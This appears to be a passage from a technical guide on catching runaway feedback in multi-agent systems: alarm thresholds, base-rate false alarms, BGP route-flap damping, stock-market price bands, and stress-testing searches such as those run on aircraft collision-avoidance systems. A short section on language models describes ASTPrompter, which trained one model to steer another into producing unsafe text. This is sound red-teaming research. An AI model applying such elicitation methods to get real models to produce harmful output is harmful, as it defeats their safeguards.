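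The fix works only if cost records arrive promptly. If they arrive three days late, the log still shows a cost of $60 on day 12, so the ratio appears to be 5, three times its starting value, and B triggers another false alarm. The engineer could wait for each day's cost record before judging that day, but A's price doubles in those three days.

The extra requirement also delays some real alarms. Suppose the cost triples and the price then runs away at A's rate. The ratio starts at a third of its normal value and must grow sixfold to pass the limit, which takes eight days. By then the price is $670, although $300 would have kept the usual markup.

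### Adding a test for oscillation

To detect oscillation, she looks for four reversals in a row. The price must move at least $20 (20% of the starting price) before and after each reversal, and the last of the three swings between the reversals must be at least 80% as large as the first.

Trace C goes 100, 140, 80, 110, 95, 100. Only the reversals at 140 and 80 have large enough moves on both sides, so C counts as healthy. The shrinkage rule matters for disturbances that fade more slowly. If the deviations start at +50 and each is −0.8 times the last, seven reversals are large enough, but in any four consecutive reversals the third swing is only 64% as large as the first.

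Trace D has troughs on days 10 and 21 and peaks on days 11 and 22, and every swing is about $40. The peak on day 22 is the fourth reversal, but it counts only once the price has fallen $20 from it, which happens on day 27. D therefore meets the condition in a 40-day log. It can't meet it in a 20-day log, whichever day the log starts, because the shortest stretch of D that meets the condition spans 23 days.

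| Condition | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price growth | Day 5 | Day 12 (false alarm) | Passes | Passes |
| Ratio growth | Day 5 | Day 15 (false alarm) | Passes | Passes |
| Ratio growth, and ratio above twice its start | Day 5 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The same, with cost records three days late | Day 5 | Day 12 (false alarm) | Passes | Passes |
| Oscillation, 20-day log | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
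| Oscillation, 40-day log | Passes | Passes | Passes | Day 27 |

### Whether trace D is a failure

D looks like the petrol stations' undercutting cycles, and it isn't obviously bad. The average price is about $78, so customers on the whole pay less than they would at a steady $100. The shop sells below cost on only one day in eleven, and then by 13 cents. But a customer who orders one day too late pays 67% more.

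The trace doesn't show that agents are reacting to one another, since a single shop marking down its stock on a fixed schedule could also produce it.

The program should therefore report D only as a sustained oscillation. Whether D is a failure should depend on a written purpose. D fails if the purpose is for customers who order in the same week to pay within 25% of one another, but passes if the purpose is to keep the average price below $100.

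### Why most alarms may be false

A specification can sort test cases almost perfectly and still raise mostly false alarms in use, because runaways are rare. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 is a runaway, and the specification catches 95% of runaways and wrongly flags 1% of healthy runs. In 100,000 runs, it catches 95 of the 100 runaways and flags 999 of the 99,900 healthy runs. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are real.

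In general, if p is the share of runs that are runaways, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

| Runaways among all runs | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms that are real | 99% | 91% | 49% | 9% | 0.9% |

An engineer who tests on equal numbers of good and bad runs will see the 99% and may expect it to hold after deployment. In a less extreme example, about 62% of the alarms from George and colleagues' combined detector were real when 3.6% of runs were bad. At its false-alarm rate of about 2%, only about 4% of alarms would have been real if 1 run in 1,000 had been bad.

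Better detection hardly helps. Even if the specification caught every runaway, only 9.1% of alarms would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead raises that share to 49%. A second check also works well if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If the engineer reruns every flagged case with the loop cut, and this test confirms 95% of real runaways and 5% of false alarms, about 64% of the confirmed cases are real.

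If the 1% applies to each day instead of each run, and the days are independent, 26% of healthy 30-day runs will trigger at least one false alarm.

Whether 9% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If someone spends ten minutes checking each alarm, finding one real runaway takes just under two hours, which may be acceptable. If each alarm automatically freezes prices, the shop interrupts more than ten healthy runs for every runaway it stops.

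### Route-flap damping

Internet routing provides a well-documented case of an automatic threshold that penalized legitimate changes. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which blocks of addresses they can reach. In route flapping, a faulty link keeps failing and recovering, so the network behind it repeatedly withdraws and re-announces its route, and each message makes other routers recalculate theirs.

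The technical standard *BGP Route Flap Damping* (RFC 2439; Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan, 1998) describes how flapping can feed on itself. An overloaded router may fail, which puts more load on other routers and may make them fail too. In the worst case the result is a stable oscillation, and the standard reports that this had already happened.

Their remedy gives every route a penalty score. Each withdrawal adds 1, and the score decays exponentially over time. When it rises above a cutoff, the router suppresses the route, meaning that it stops using it. When the score falls below a lower "reuse" threshold, the router accepts the route again. If a route fails every m minutes and the score has a half-life of H minutes, the score just after each failure approaches

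1 / (1 − 2^(−m/H))

With four failures per half-life, the score rises from 1 to 1.84, 2.55 and 3.14, and eventually levels off at about 6.3. With one failure per half-life it never exceeds 2, so a cutoff of 2 would miss that route however long it flapped. Villamizar and colleagues therefore recommend a half-life considerably longer than the period of the flapping. The 20-day log missed trace D for a similar reason.

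The aim was to avoid slowing down routes that were generally well behaved. Router makers chose the actual numbers. Cisco's defaults, on a scale a thousand times larger, added 1,000 points for a withdrawal and 500 for a change in a route's details, such as the path it takes. The cutoff was 2,000, the reuse threshold was 750 and the half-life was 15 minutes. A route could be suppressed for at most an hour. One that failed three times at two-minute intervals would be suppressed for about 28 minutes.

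Mao, Govindan and colleagues (2002), in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence*, showed that a single failure could be enough. When a network withdraws a route, its neighbours don't know at first that the destination is unreachable. Each tries a path through another neighbour, announces it, discovers that it doesn't work either, and tries a longer one. In their worked example, five routers all connect to one another, and a sixth connects to only one of them. After one withdrawal, the sixth router receives three announcements of new paths and then a withdrawal. That adds up to

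3 × 500 + 1,000 = 2,500

minus a little decay, which is well above Cisco's cutoff. Even after the original link recovers, the sixth router can't reach the destination for at least 15 minutes.

They also simulated larger groups in which a link failed once and recovered. With damping, the route could take up to an hour to become usable again, compared with less than 30 seconds without it. The European operators' forum RIPE recommended not suppressing a route before its fourth flap, but this didn't prevent the problem because one failure can produce four messages. The simulated groups were simplified, but Mao and colleagues also reproduced the effect on four connected nodes using real Cisco and Juniper routers.

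The variable was wrong as well as the threshold. The score was meant to measure how unreliable a route was, but it counted messages, which other routers' reactions multiplied. Pei, Massey and Zhang likewise found in simulations that damping worked as intended only when flapping persisted. Mao and colleagues proposed excluding from the score changes that all go in one direction, as they typically do when routers try longer and longer paths after a failure. This removed the problem in every layout they studied.

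Many operators simply turned damping off. Pelsser, Bush and colleagues (2014), in *Making Route Flap Damping Usable*, also known as RFC 7196, later recommended a smaller change than Mao's, which was to keep the scoring and raise the cutoff. They relied on a week of measurements from 2010, in which 3% of address blocks caused 36% of the messages at one router:

| Cutoff | Address blocks suppressed | Share of all blocks | Reduction in messages |
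|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43,342 | 13.16% | 47% |
| 6,000 | 4,352 | 1.32% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 720 | 0.22% | 11% |
| 20,000 | 261 | 0.08% | 7% |

Raising the cutoff from 2,000 to 6,000 spares nine tenths of the blocks suppressed at 2,000 but keeps two fifths of the reduction in messages. Pelsser and colleagues advise operators to use at least 6,000, or at least 12,000 if they are cautious. The figures don't give a false-alarm rate, because they don't separate the suppressed blocks that were unstable from those that were only well connected.

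Raising the cutoff can also disable the test without anyone noticing. No suppression may last more than 60 minutes, so the score must be able to fall to 750 within four half-lives, which caps it at 750 × 2⁴, or 12,000. An operator who raised the cutoff to 12,000 and changed nothing else might therefore never suppress a route. Pelsser and colleagues warn that the settings impose such a maximum, and also require router makers to raise a separate built-in limit to at least 50,000.

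They advised router makers not to change the default cutoffs, to avoid disrupting existing networks. RIPE suggested that makers might raise the default to 6,000, but noted that this could surprise operators who relied on it. The old defaults remained. In *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping* (2020), Gray, Mosig and colleagues announced and withdrew test routes at set intervals and tracked where they disappeared. At least 9% of the networks they measured still used damping, and feedback from almost 50 operators suggested that about 60% used the makers' defaults.

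### Price bands in the US stock market

Damping can cut off a route for an hour. Limit up-limit down, a threshold used by American stock exchanges, has a milder penalty. The Securities and Exchange Commission approved it as a pilot in 2012, two years after the Flash Crash, and made it permanent in 2019.

The LULD Plan sets a band around each share's average trade price over the previous five minutes. The band is usually 5% either way for shares in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000 and some exchange-traded products, and it is 10% for most others priced above $3. No trade may happen outside the band. If the lowest asking price falls to the lower limit, or the highest bid rises to the upper one, traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel the orders at that limit. If any are left, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and can extend the pause by another five.

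The 15 seconds let a brief spike pass without a halt, and the moving average lets prices adjust to real news. If trace B had been a share price, a jump to $300 would have caused a pause, but not a permanent ban on the new price. However, the moving average can also let a steady rise go undetected. If trades are evenly spread and the price rises by 1% a minute, it stays only about 2.5% above its five-minute average. It would never reach a 5% band, despite rising 82% in an hour.

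It is hard to say how many halts are unnecessary. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, compared the bands with the single-stock circuit breakers they replaced. Pauses became rarer for the large shares with narrower bands and more frequent for the rest. Clearly erroneous trades, measured by the number cancelled, did not appear to fall. The comparison covers two different periods, so market conditions may explain part of the result, but it gives no sign that the extra pauses prevented bad trades.

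The most conspicuous test came on the morning of 24 August 2015, when American prices fell sharply at the open after a sell-off in Asia. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* gives figures from an SEC staff study. There were 1,278 trading halts, and 1,058 of them affected 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. About 80% of such products had none. Nearly half of the shares these funds held had not started trading on the New York Stock Exchange at the open, so traders had little basis for judging what a fund was worth.

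In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy attribute the fund halts to a surge in volume combined with a withdrawal of traders willing to buy and sell. A pause in such a market gives those traders time to return, so the halts weren't simply errors.

But some halts probably delayed the recovery. WisdomTree's *ETFs* (2016), a blog post by a company that issues such funds, says that rising prices triggered halts as well as falling ones. This is likely under the rule, because if a fund drops from $100 to $70 and trades there for five minutes, its average becomes $70 and the top of a 10% band is $77, so a rapid return to $100 hits the upper limit. The ratio test had the same fault on trace B, where it flagged a recovery from a dip as a runaway. ICI, the fund industry's association, adds that exchanges had no common procedure for reopening after a halt, which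 may have made prices more volatile. Both WisdomTree and ICI have an interest in blaming the rules instead of the funds.

To settle the question, someone would have to label each halt rather than just count them, for example by checking whether the price after reopening was closer to the value of the fund's holdings than the price before.

### Checking a specification before relying on it

A fair check of the shop's specification needs cases other than the four traces, because the engineer chose the thresholds while looking at those traces. The check takes five steps.

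1. **Collect labelled cases of both kinds.** People who didn't write the specification should decide which runs were failures, preferably without seeing its verdicts. Gray and colleagues did something similar when they asked the operators of every network they had measured whether it used damping. Among the 73 usable answers, their method had correctly identified 13 of the 15 networks that did and had wrongly accused none of the other 58. That is a good result, but it is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 5% at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, an engineer needs about 3,000 healthy runs without a single false alarm. Real runaways will be scarce, so she will have to create most of them by planting faults, and her results will then depend on the faults she thought of.

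2. **Hold some cases back.** She should set them aside before choosing any number and use them only once. All the data from one run or incident should stay on the same side of the split, because neighbouring days are too similar to count as new cases. Two fresh traces are enough to expose weaknesses in the shop's specification. A price that grows by 8% a day passes $1,000 on day 30 without an alarm, because its log growth is only 0.077. And if the log happens to start during a clearance sale at $40, an immediate return to $100 counts as a runaway, since the ratio has risen to 2.5 times its starting value. Using the median ratio of the previous month as the starting value would avoid the second error if the sale was short.

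3. **Change the window lengths.** A verdict that flips when the window changes slightly needs a better justification than convenience. The next table applies the 0.10 growth limit to the price-to-cost ratio, without the doubling requirement.

| Window | A triggers an alarm on | A's price by then | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Day 3 | $204 | False alarm |
| 5 days | Day 5 | $328 | False alarm |
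| 10 days | Day 10 | $1,078 | False alarm |
| 11 days | Day 11 | $1,367 | Passes |

An 11-day window would be enough on its own to clear B, but A's price at the first alarm would be four times what it is with a five-day window. The oscillation test misses D with any window shorter than 23 days and catches it with any window of 28 days or more. With a window of 23 to 27 days, the result depends on the day the log begins.

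4. **Run it without letting it act.** Pelsser and colleagues suggest a test mode in which a router calculates the penalties but suppresses nothing. For the shop, a few weeks of this would show how many alarms to expect per day. Reading a sample of them would show how many are real at the actual base rate, which no set of planted faults can do.

5. **Record who set each threshold and why.** The exchanges do this for the price bands. When they proposed moving nearly all exchange-traded products into the group with the narrower bands, the LULD Plan amendment named its sponsors and stated its purpose. The shop's record could be much shorter:

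| Threshold | Set by | Reason | Review when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log growth of 0.10 over five days | Pricing engineer | The fastest healthy rise last year was 50% in five days | The shop adds a new repricing agent |
| Twice the starting ratio | Head of purchasing | Healthy markups never doubled, even in shortages | Cost records start arriving late |
| Swings of $20 | Customer service | Complaints begin at about this size | The usual price changes |
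| 40-day log | Pricing engineer | Covers at least two cycles of up to 14 days | Someone reports a slower cycle |

The last column matters because the reason for a threshold can stop applying while the threshold stays in place. Engineers introduced route-flap damping when routers were too weak to handle the flood of messages. According to Gray and colleagues, routers had become more powerful by 2006, but the default cutoff of 2,000 was still in Cisco's routers in 2014.

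## Using the specification to search simulations for failures

Planted faults test a specification only against failures that somebody has already imagined. To look for others, an engineer can run a simulation repeatedly while a program uses the violation margin to adjust the simulation towards failure. Researchers who test control systems call this falsification.

### How the search works

The program can change starting conditions (such as prices or stock), agent settings (such as markups or prompts), delays before agents see new data, and outside shocks (such as a jump in costs). It then works in a loop:

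1. Choose a first candidate, meaning one value for everything that can change, within ranges the engineer has set.
2. Run the simulation and record the trace, the candidate and the random seeds.
3. Calculate the violation margin.
4. Change the candidate slightly and run the simulation again. Keep the change if the margin falls, and otherwise usually go back.
5. From time to time, start again from a new random candidate, since small changes can lead to a dead end.
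6. Stop when the budget runs out, then rerun and examine every candidate with a negative margin.

For example, the warehouse agent from the discussion of delay starts with a surplus of 10 units and each day removes a fixed fraction of the surplus shown in its data. Suppose the specification requires that the stock never fall more than 20 units below target in the first 12 days.

| Run | Age of data | Fraction removed | Largest shortage | Margin | Decision |
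|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current | 0.5 | 0 | 20 | Starting point |
| 2 | 1 day | 0.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 | Keep |
| 3 | 1 day | 0.3 | 0.1 | 19.9 | Go back |
| 4 | 2 days | 0.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | Keep |
| 5 | 2 days | 0.8 | 23.3 | −3.3 | Failure |

The first four runs all pass, but the margin at a fraction of 0.5 falls as the data get older, which guides the search towards the failure.

### Rewarding likely failures

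A search for the lowest margin may return a failure that would never happen in practice. Adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced in 2015, rewards both closeness to failure and likelihood. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the fullest account. At each step the program chooses a disturbance x, such as a pilot's turn, and receives a reward:

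- R_E, a fixed bonus, if the run ends in failure
- −d if the run ends without failure, where d is the "miss distance", a measure of how close it came
- ln p(x | s) at every earlier step, where p(x | s) is the likelihood of disturbance x in state s

A run's total reward is the sum of the rewards at each step. Adding the logarithms of likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, so among runs that fail, the most likely one scores highest. For runaway feedback, d can be the violation margin.

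The bonus for a failure, R_E, has to be large enough that failures outscore near misses. Suppose one run fails with a total log-likelihood of −60, and another misses by 5 with a total of −40. Their scores are R_E − 60 and −45, so the near miss wins if R_E is below 15. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, instead give failures a reward of 0 and subtract a large penalty from runs that don't fail, 10,000 in one example. Anyone copying their general formula should check the sign of its likelihood term. They subtract a term that they recommend making proportional to log P(a), which taken literally would favour unlikely actions, although their explanation makes clear that they mean to favour likely ones.

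The likelihood term can also bias the search against slow failures. If an ordinary step has a log-likelihood of −1, a runaway that takes 40 ordinary steps scores −40 before the bonus. A failure that takes five steps, one of them a very unlikely disturbance with a log-likelihood of −15, scores −19. Measuring each disturbance against the most ordinary one removes this bias, because ordinary steps then score zero. Koren and colleagues use a measure with this property, distance from the average action, in their example of a pedestrian crossing in front of a self-driving car.

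Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Their program controlled the simulation only through its random seeds, so it didn't need access to the software's internal state, and it could reproduce any run by replaying the seeds. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of choices and returns more often to branches that have scored well. To avoid settling too early, it adds a bonus for branches it has rarely tried:

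estimated score + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the current point in the tree, n is the number of times the search took this branch from there, and c sets the strength of the bonus.

In 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, the search found 18 near-collisions, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Plain random sampling with the same computing time found none. With three aircraft, the search found 25 in 100. In some of these, the aircraft had coordinated in pairs, each got conflicting messages from the other two, and all three received instructions to hold the same climb rate. The developers already knew about this fault. These counts don't estimate how often near-collisions happen, because the starting positions made conflict likely.

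The search also found oscillations in TCAS, the older system that ACAS X was meant to replace. Simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to a first instruction and three to later ones. In one case, two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilots had responded, so following the instructions brought them closer together. TCAS then reversed the instructions, but as in the warehouse, each correction was based on a situation that had already changed, and the aircraft crossed three times before the near-collision.

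### Applications to language models

Few published searches of this kind involve language models, and hardly any look for feedback between several agents. *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey et al., 2025) applies adaptive stress testing to language models that plan from unreliable sensor data. The search looks for unsafe or undesired outputs from the planner, and some of the changes it tests only rephrase the prompt.

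*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier application, comes somewhat closer to a loop. It trained one language model to continue a conversation so that a second model would produce unsafe text. The reward depended on how unsafe the second model's reply was, how unsafe the two models' texts were in combination, and how likely the second model would have been to write the first model's text itself. Scoring the texts in combination can detect harm that neither contains alone. But the second model never changed during training, and the test lasted only three rounds.

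"Multi-agent" in a paper's title often refers to the agents doing the testing. In *Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation* (2026), one agent questions a single target and another judges the conversation afterwards. *Configurable multi-agent framework for scalable and realistic testing of llm-based agents* (2025) likewise uses two agents to test conversational software. *When Stress Becomes Signal* (2026) studies systems of several language-model agents, but it measures how their responses to stress are distributed and doesn't search for the worst case. Engineers looking for runaway feedback between such agents will therefore have to adapt methods from aviation and control engineering, with less evidence about how well those methods work on language-model agents.

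### Which conditions guide a search

A price ceiling is easy to check but can mislead a search. Suppose the ceiling is $1,000 and the limit on log growth is 0.10 per round. In one ten-round run, the price stays at $900. In another, it starts at $100 and rises by 9% per round to $237.

| Margin | Steady at $900 | Rising from $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, in dollars | 100 | 763 |
| Ceiling, in logarithms | 0.11 | 1.44 |
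| Growth limit | 0.10 | 0.014 |

The steady price is closer to failure by either ceiling margin, so a search using either one would try higher starting prices. The growth margin correctly ranks the rising price as more worrying.

Logarithms still help when every run starts from the same price. In the fly-book loop, a $100 book passes the ceiling in round 10, and over half of the dollar increase by then comes in the last three rounds. Measured in dollars, a run stopped after five rounds would show little sign of the problem. In logarithms, each round contributes a tenth of the rise. Logarithms also keep a single million-dollar listing from dominating an average over all listings in a simulation.

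The repeated-state test can't guide a search, because a state either matches an earlier one or doesn't. A better guide is the number of fields in which the current state differs from the most similar state at least two rounds earlier. For the website agents, if only the number of open tickets differs, this distance is 1, and the search can try to bring it to 0.

The oscillation test from the shop's specification also returns only yes or no. The engineer can turn it into a number by finding the largest swing size at which the test still detects an oscillation. For trace D over 40 days, this is about $40, so a limit of $20 gives a margin of about −$20.

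### Combining margins

A search for several kinds of failure has to compare numbers in different units. In signal temporal logic, the margin of "A and B" is the smaller of the two margins. *Counterexample Classification against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes a specification that requires a car's speed to stay below 90 and its engine below 4,000 revolutions per minute. If the speed reaches 85 and the engine 3,950, the margins are 5 and 50. The combined margin is 5, which comes from the speed, even though the engine is proportionally closer to its limit (1.3% below it, compared with 5.6% for the speed).

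The engineer can put margins on a common scale by comparing each with its usual value in healthy runs:

scaled margin = (limit − value) / (limit − usual value)

A typical healthy run then scores 1, a run at the limit scores 0, and a failure scores below 0. Here is an example for one candidate:

| Condition | Usual value | Limit | This run | Unscaled margin | Scaled margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
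| Average log growth | 0 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Separation between paired runs | 1% | 10% | 5% | 5 | 0.56 |
| Repeated swings | $4 | $20 | $18 | 2 | 0.125 |

Without scaling, growth would nearly always have the smallest margin because its values are so small. The scaled margins show that this run is closest to an oscillation failure. Measuring separation takes two runs per candidate instead of one.

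Averaging the scaled margins would be a mistake, because two healthy values could hide a failure in the third. Taking the smallest avoids this but ignores progress on the other conditions. If a change to the candidate lowers the growth margin from 0.60 to 0.20, the minimum stays at 0.125. A smooth minimum responds to all three:

−(1/k) × ln(e^(−k·m₁) + e^(−k·m₂) + e^(−k·m₃))

With k = 5, the same change lowers the smooth minimum from 0.087 to 0.007. The smooth minimum is always below the true minimum and can be negative when nothing has failed, so it should be used to guide the search but not to determine whether a run failed.

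It is simpler and probably safer to run three searches, each with a third of the budget and each trying to violate a different condition. That way, growth failures that are easy to find don't use up the time meant for finding oscillations.

### The cost of rare failures

A guided search can find a failure but doesn't show how often such failures happen. To estimate a probability p by plain sampling, an engineer runs N random simulations and counts the failures. The standard error, as a share of p, is

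√((1 − p) / (p × N))

If the failure probability p is 1 in 10,000 per run, estimating it with a relative standard error of 10% takes about a million runs, which would contain about 100 failures. At one minute per run, that is almost two years on one machine. Having a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure still takes about 30,000 runs.

Multilevel splitting reduces the computation needed by dividing the path to failure into stages. For example, the engineer might set three intermediate levels of the margin, with failure as the fourth, so that a run reaching one level has a 10% chance of reaching the next.

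1. Start 3,600 runs. About 360 reach the first level.
2. Save the full state of each of these runs when it first reaches the level, and continue from it ten times with fresh random numbers. This gives another 3,600 runs, of which about 360 reach the second level.
3. Do the same for the third level and for failure.
4. Multiply the shares that succeeded: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000.

If runs were independent, each stage would add 0.9 / (0.1 × 3,600), or 0.0025, to the squared relative error. Four stages would add about 0.01, which is a relative error of about 10%. They need 14,400 runs in total, most of them partial, which is about 70 times fewer than plain sampling needs.

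In practice the saving is smaller because ten runs that continue from the same state tend to have similar outcomes. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the variance in each of the last three stages is multiplied by

1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8

The same accuracy then takes about 34,000 runs. That is still about 30 times fewer than a million, but the calculation ignores similarities between runs that share an ancestor from an earlier stage. If all the failures descend from two or three of the original runs, the estimate may be badly wrong. Repeating the procedure several times from scratch shows how much its results vary.

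The method also depends on the levels. If the worst failures begin in runs that look healthy until a sudden jump, few of those runs will pass the first level, and the estimate will usually be too low. For language-model agents, a saved state has to include every agent's context, files, scheduled jobs and unread messages. Each of the ten continuations also needs fresh random numbers, since deterministic agents would make them all identical.

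### Failures that satisfy only the formula

A search can lower the margin in ways that meet the specification's wording but reveal nothing useful. For example, if a simulation rounds prices to the nearest cent, a search for fast growth may start a book at $0.01. If the price then rises to $0.02 within five days, its log growth averages 0.14 per day, which counts as a runaway under a limit of 0.10.

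The engineer could prevent this with plausibility limits, allowing only starting prices that appear in the shop's records and only delays and shocks of a size that has occurred or that somebody can explain. The limits should apply to what the search controls, not to the agents' responses. A rule that rejected every run with an absurd price would have discarded the fly-book spiral, which probably began at an ordinary price.

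A starting state can be implausible even if each value in it is ordinary. Lee and colleagues found one near-collision in which it was unclear how the aircraft could have reached their initial positions. Starting the simulation earlier and letting the agents reach the state themselves would settle such doubts.

Hardy and colleagues' results support including likelihood in the score. When they trained the attacking model only to produce unsafe text, its prompts became less natural. But the reliability of a likelihood estimate depends on the model used to calculate it. Some of the near-collisions in Lee and colleagues' study involved sudden, aggressive manoeuvres. The simulation left out the traffic alerts that warn real pilots in advance, so such manoeuvres are even rarer in reality than its probabilities suggest.

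The search also often finds failures just past the threshold. Adaptive stress testing gives every failure the same bonus, however severe, and then favors only more likely failures. With a limit of $20, an engineer should expect many swings of $20.01. She can repeat the search with a limit of $30 to check for more serious ones.

She should then replay each failure in three ways:

- With the same seeds, to check that it is reproducible. If the agents run on a commercial service that she can't seed, she has to store their outputs and play those back.
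- With new seeds but the same settings. A failure in 90 of 100 replays is a more urgent problem than one in a single replay.
- In a different simulator or with the real software, as Mao and colleagues did when they reproduced their routing result on commercial routers. A bug in the first simulator is unlikely to appear in both.

The loop-cutting test shows whether a failure needs feedback at all, and the engineer can build it into the search. Lee and colleagues' differential version runs two simulations side by side and looks for disturbances that make one system fail but not the other. For feedback, these would be the closed loop and the open-loop baseline. At the end of a run, the score is:

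| | Fails | Doesn't fail |
|---|---|---|
| Closed loop | +R_E | −d₁ |
| Open-loop baseline | −R_E | +d₂ |

The method adds the log-likelihoods of both runs at each step. Lee and colleagues used it on 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best runs from each. They found 28 near-collisions with ACAS X that TCAS avoided, and 39 with TCAS that ACAS X avoided.

Two changes would make the method better suited to feedback. The first is to cap d₂, because otherwise the search can improve its score by making the baseline calmer without bringing the closed loop closer to failure. The second is to fix the outside shocks in advance, as in any loop-cutting test. In Lee and colleagues' method, both simulations get the same seed, but it can produce different disturbances once the simulations behave differently.

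### Grouping the failures

After finding one failure, a search may return hundreds of slight variations of it, such as the same price spiral starting at $100, $101 and $102. Zhang and colleagues group failing traces by how they violate the specification. Their program splits the specification into simpler conditions, where violating any one makes a trace fail, and checks which ones each trace violates. It can also divide the time window into k parts to distinguish the order of events. More parts give finer groups, but the number of groups grows exponentially with k.

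The program doesn't have to check every group, because many groups contain narrower ones, and any trace in a narrower group is also in the wider one. The program arranges the groups from narrow to wide and starts in the middle, so each check makes many others unnecessary. For the speed and engine specification with k = 4, this took under 2,000 seconds, while checking every group took more than 10,000.

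They tried the method on 30 failing traces for each specification. For the car, two traces broke only the speed limit and six broke only the engine limit, so the other 22 must have broken both. An engineer who checked a few traces at random could easily miss the two that broke only the speed limit. For a fuel controller, 11 traces matched a pattern of the air-fuel ratio being too high and then too low, and none matched only the reverse order.

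These groups describe the symptoms of failures, not their causes. A delay in cost data and an excessive markup could both produce the same price growth, and the same delay could cause growth in one run and oscillation in another. The engineer should therefore also compare the settings that led to each failure and check which ones she can return to normal while the failure still occurs.

Zhang and colleagues suggest using the groups during the search to find more varied failures. *ProbeLLM* (2026), a method for finding questions that a single language model answers wrongly, already balances returning to areas where failures recur with exploring areas it has rarely tried. A search for feedback could similarly give a smaller reward for each additional failure from the same group.

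### What an empty search means

Lee and colleagues' search found no near-collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. They couldn't tell whether a near-collision was impossible in those encounters or the search had missed one. Formal verification can prove that a model has no failures, but the model usually has to be much simpler.

If 30,000 random runs contain no failure, the probability of failure is at most about 1 in 10,000, at the 95% confidence level. This bound holds only for the simulated conditions, and Koren and colleagues point out that the method needs accurate models of everyone involved. A guided search gives no such bound because its runs aren't a random sample. The probability of the most likely failure it finds doesn't usefully limit the total risk either. A million different failures, each with a probability of 1 in a billion, could have a combined probability as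 high as 1 in 1,000.

A search may also find no failures because the runs never tested the condition. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), which presents a tool for calculating margins, describes a system that must grant every request within five time units. If no request arrives, the system passes automatically. In one trace, the ordinary margin of 1 measures only how far the input was from counting as a request, although it looks like a narrow pass. The tool can calculate a separate margin for the system's response, which is infinite here. An engineer who sees many infinite response margins should change the inputs before drawing any conclusion.

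She can also measure how well the search works by planting a fault, such as a discount rule that pushes the loop gain above 1 only when stock falls below ten units. If 12 of 20 searches with different seeds find it, a single search misses this kind of fault about 40% of the time, and five independent searches all miss it about 1% of the time. They could still miss a fault that requires a rarer combination of events.
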